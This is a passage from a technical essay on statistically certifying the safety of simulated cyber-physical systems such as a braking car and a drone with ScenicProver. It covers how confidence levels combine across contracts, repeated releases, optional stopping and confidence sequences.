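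The product of the confidence levels can then be too high. Suppose each run violates exactly one of two contracts, each with probability ½, and a team checks each contract at 93.7% confidence on the same four runs. A contract with no violations in four runs gets an upper bound of 49.9% on its violation probability, just below the true 50%. This happens to each contract in 6.25% of campaigns but never to both at once, so both bounds are correct in only 87.5% of campaigns. The product rule gives 87.8%, which is too high, while the union bound gives c₁ + c₂ − 1, or 87.4%, which is valid.

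When the contracts tend to fail on the same runs, sharing those runs raises the joint confidence, because a sample that misleads about one contract tends to mislead about the other too. Adding the contracts' error probabilities is always valid, though, and gives up little confidence compared with multiplying their confidence levels. For two contracts at 99.9%, the sum gives a joint confidence of 0.998000 instead of 0.998001, and for a hundred it gives 0.900 instead of 0.905. The sum is the safer choice for a team that isn't sure its evidence is independent.

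### The braking system

In the first case study, a simulated car follows another and must always stay more than five metres behind it. Radar, laser and camera each estimate the distance, and a filter passes on the median of the three. If the median falls below a threshold, a safety filter overrides the throttle and brakes fully. The simulated sensors add errors to the true distance. The radar sometimes reads too high when the car ahead is narrow, the laser sometimes reads too low in rain or snow, and the camera always has a small random error.

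| Contract | Evidence | Probability that it holds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate distance | Simulation, with a proof for some scenes | 95.59% | 99.9% |
| Accurate speed | Assumption | 100% | Uses none |
| Full braking when too close | Proof | 100% | Uses none |
| Brakes slow the car as specified | Assumption | 99% | 99.9% |
| Whole system keeps its distance | Composition rule and proof | 94.59% | 99.8% |

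Only the perception and brake rows use any of the budgets. The system's violation probability is therefore at most 4.41% + 1% = 5.41%, and its confidence is 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.998.

Vin and colleagues did not test the brakes. They entered 99% at 99.9% confidence on the grounds that outside testing could establish it. That would take 688 trips without a failure. Each trial would have to be a whole trip, not a single use of the brakes, because the contract requires every full-braking command on a trip to have its specified effect.

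For some scenes, the proof uses the fact that if two of the three readings are within 0.1 metres of the truth, so is the median. The radar's specification applies when the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's applies when the weather is clear. When both conditions are met, the distance is accurate whatever the camera reports. ScenicProver can check both conditions before it simulates a scene, so it counts these scenes as passes and simulates only the rest. In eight hours this method covered 5,519 scenes, about 35% of them without simulation. Testing perception in all conditions for the same time gave 3,594 usable scenes, a perception figure of 92.55% and a system claim of 91.55%.

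This saving can explain only a small part of the three-percentage-point gain that Vin and colleagues attribute to it. If the excluded scenes contain no violations, both campaigns estimate the same violation probability, and the larger number of scenes only narrows the margin. The campaign over all conditions found 220 violations in 3,594 scenes, or 6.1%. At that rate, 5,519 scenes would raise the perception figure from 92.55% to about 92.8%. It reached 95.59% because the second campaign recorded only 197 violations, or 3.6%.

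Such a large difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The simulated sensors may sometimes have violated their specifications in the excluded scenes, in which case ScenicProver counted bad trips as good ones. Alternatively, the two campaigns may have differed in some other way. The published logs are consistent with either explanation, so the comparison between 94.59% and 91.55% is weak evidence for the method.

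### The drone

The drone case shows the effect of excluding scenes more clearly, because neither campaign found a violation. The drone must stay more than one metre from a wall and from the floor. It makes two estimates of its position, one from satellite navigation and one from a camera combined with motion sensors, and acts on the smaller clearance. A speed limiter slows its approach as the clearance shrinks. With good satellite reception and moderate wind, the specifications limit each position error to 0.3 metres, and Vin and colleagues proved that the whole drone then meets its contract.

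| Eight hours of testing | Simulated scenes | Scenes covered by proof | Probability that the contract holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 1,752 | 0 | 99.61% |
| Only conditions outside the proof | 1,738 | 1,980 | 99.81% |

Both claims have 99.9% confidence. The proof covers 53% of scenes, so it cuts the bound on the violation probability roughly in half, from 0.39% to 0.19%. In general, when the tests show no violations, a proof that covers a share s of scenes multiplies the bound by about 1 − s.

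The contract has three guarantees, one for clearance and two for progress towards the wall and the floor. ScenicProver tests them jointly, counting a run as a pass only if all three hold. If it had tested them separately and added the results, the 1,752 runs would have supported a pass probability of only 98.8% at 99.7% confidence.

Vin and colleagues wrote the proofs for the braking system by hand, which took significant time. For the drone, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote them in a few minutes. Using AI-written proofs does not weaken the claim, because ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved from the contracts and Lean checks every proof. However, an error in a contract would still go undetected.

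### What the confidence level leaves out

The 99.9% confidence level accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample of simulated scenes, but not for the possibility that a specification is wrong. ScenicProver gives the sensor specifications probability 1. If they failed in 0.35% of the scenes that the proof covers, and each failure led to a violation, they would add 0.19 percentage points to the violation probability, as much as the whole certified bound. An engineer can allow for such failures by entering a lower probability, as Vin and colleagues did for the brakes.

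It also does not cover the difference between the simulator and the world. Vin and colleagues state that their guarantee is sound for the simulated system and leave this difference for future work. The guarantee also depends on the scene description, because a rare hazard left out of the scenes has probability zero in every test.

The braking contract also assumes that both cars drive at no more than 5.4 metres per second, about 19 km/h. A trip in which either car drives faster satisfies the contract automatically, so the 94.59% figure does not measure how well the system brakes at higher speeds.

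*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which studies vision-based aircraft landing and drone racing, has similar limits. Its contract gives a range of acceptable position estimates for each true position, and the paper proves that the aircraft is safe if its estimates always stay within that range. Li, Yang and colleagues then sample positions and lighting conditions, count how often the estimate is in range, and use Hoeffding's inequality to get a probability with a confidence level. That probability applies to single images from a distribution they chose, but the safety proof needs every image during a landing to be in range. If each image has a 1% chance of violating the contract, the union bound on the chance of any violation in 100 images is 100%. Their algorithm also fits the contract to the same samples it uses to measure how often the contract holds, although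 Hoeffding's inequality requires a contract fixed beforehand. Fresh samples would solve the second problem.

The survey *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that proofs, statistics, simulation results and field observations differ in strength and "should not be collapsed into a single confidence score". ScenicProver reports one pair of numbers but also prints the full argument, listing the proof, test or assumption behind each contract. A regulator needs that list because two systems with the same 94.59% at 99.8% confidence could depend on very different assumptions.

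### Replacing a module

If the company retrains the camera's neural network, it has to repeat only the perception tests. If a supplier stops making a component, Pacti can use the system's contract and the contracts of the remaining parts to calculate what a replacement must do.

Proofs about the other modules remain valid because they hold on every possible trip, but test results may not, since a new controller can change the distribution of trips. If it follows the car ahead more closely, perception has to work at distances that were rare in the old tests. The old perception figure may be wrong even though the perception module has not changed. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* lists re-assurance after an update among the problems that still need stronger theory.

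### Confidence spent over many releases

If the company tests each new version at 95% confidence, the 5% chances of a wrong certificate add up over versions as they do over modules. Testing until a version passes is even riskier. If a team keeps making small changes to a module that stays slightly too risky, and each version has a 5% chance of passing a fresh test by luck, the chance that at least one of 14 versions passes is 51%.

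The remedy is to share one δ among all the versions. In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) calculated how many labelled examples this requires for software that automatically tests every new version of a model. The table shows the numbers needed to estimate accuracy to within one percentage point at 99.99% confidence, using Hoeffding's inequality.

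| Use of the test set | δ per version | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| One version | δ | 46,000 |
| 32 versions, results hidden from the developers | δ/32 | 63,000 |
| 32 versions, developers see pass or fail each time | δ/2³² | 157,000 |
| 32 versions, a new test set for each | δ/32 | 2 million in total |

Showing developers the results requires more examples because each result can influence the next version. After 32 pass-or-fail results there are 2³² possible histories, and the union bound has to cover every version that a developer might submit in any of them. The number of examples still grows by less than a factor of four because it depends on δ only through its logarithm.

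A team that replaces the test set as soon as a version passes can avoid most of this penalty. Before the first pass, every answer was "fail", so there is only one possible history and δ/32 is enough. Renggli and colleagues' software offers this option. Testing until a version passes is legitimate if the team sets a maximum number of versions in advance and divides δ by it.

For a perception module with 1,000 clean runs, the bound on the failure probability at 95% confidence is 0.30% for one version. It rises to 0.64% if the 95% has to cover 32 versions, each with its own 1,000 runs, and to 2.5% if all 32 versions share the same runs and the developers see the results. Simulated runs need no labels, so a team with a simulator can generate new ones for each release. If the drone had 32 releases, each with eight hours of new tests and no violations, the claim for every release would fall from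 99.81% to 99.72% at an overall confidence of 99.9%.

A team that doesn't know how many releases there will be can give release k a share of δ/(k(k + 1)). These shares add up to at most δ however many releases there are. The 32nd release then gets δ/1,056, and its 1,000 clean runs give a bound of 0.99%.

### Stopping a test when the results look good

The same problem can arise within a single test campaign. To certify a violation probability of at most 1% at 95% confidence, a team needs 299 runs with no violations, 473 with at most one, 628 with at most two, or 773 with at most three. Each plan is valid if the team chooses it before testing. A team that starts with 299 runs and moves to the next plan whenever it sees too many violations gives a bad module several chances to pass. The table shows how often a module with a violation probability of exactly 1% would pass by each stage.

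| Runs so far | Violations allowed | Chance of having passed |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 773 | 3 | 10.7% |

If there were no limit on the number of extensions, the module would be certain to pass eventually. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) describes using the data to decide the sample size as a well-known form of p-hacking.

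Stopping early is harmless as long as every run has been clean. A module with violation probability v completes n runs without a violation with probability (1 − v)ⁿ. If it is clean after n runs, it was also clean at every earlier check, so checking more often gives it no extra chances to pass. Problems arise when a violation occurs and the team adds runs to lower the observed violation rate.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance. Vin and colleagues say that ScenicProver does this, using a number that the user specifies or the tool derives from a time budget. But each of their logs ends a few seconds after the eight-hour mark, which suggests that the tool stopped when time ran out. The number of runs could then depend slightly on the results if, for example, trips with a violation end sooner. The effect should be small with thousands of runs, and using a few timed trial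 runs to set the number beforehand would avoid it.

They also report that the version with proofs gave a stronger result for the braking system after 15 minutes than testing in all conditions gave after eight hours. At the pace in the log, about 130 simulations fit in 15 minutes. At the final violation rate, the system claim after 130 simulations would typically be about 89%, below the 91.55% it needed to exceed. A lead that early probably requires a lucky start, and if a team stopped testing because of it, the stated confidence would no longer hold.

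Budde and colleagues describe a method by Frey that allows a check after every run. It calculates in advance a stricter confidence level for each check, so that the overall level is correct. This calculation becomes very hard at around 100 to 1,000 runs, which is too few for rare violations.

A confidence sequence has no such limit. It gives a confidence interval after each run, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of these intervals are correct. A team can therefore stop at any time and for any reason, and the latest interval still has confidence at least 1 − δ (*Confidence Horizons*, 2026). *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) develops several ways to construct a confidence sequence.

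One of these, the method of mixtures, is easy to apply to pass-or-fail data. For each possible violation probability v, the team calculates how probable the observed runs are if v is correct. It also calculates the average of this probability over all values from 0 to 1, and divides the average by the figure for v. If v is the true value, this ratio behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. It starts at 1, and on average each run leaves it unchanged. Such a fortune ever reaches 20 times its starting value with probability at most 1/20. The team can therefore rule out v, at 95% confidence, as soon as the ratio passes 20. After n runs with x violations, the bound is the largest ε for which

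(n + 1) · C(n, x) · εˣ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ˣ ≥ δ.

| Result at 95% confidence | Number of runs fixed in advance | Valid at any stopping time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs, no violations | 0.30% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 runs, 10 violations | 1.69% | 2.79% |

The simple average over all values from 0 to 1 gives a looser bound than necessary when violations are rare, because most of those values are far too high. Giving more weight to small values would tighten the bound, but the team must choose the weights before testing. For estimating an average, one of the constructions by Howard and colleagues gives an interval less than twice as wide as an ordinary large-sample interval, across sample sizes that differ by a factor of 100,000.

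A confidence sequence also has no final sample size, so a team can keep updating the bound with trips recorded after release without using any more δ, provided that the module and its conditions of use stay the same. A new version of the module needs its own sequence and share of δ.
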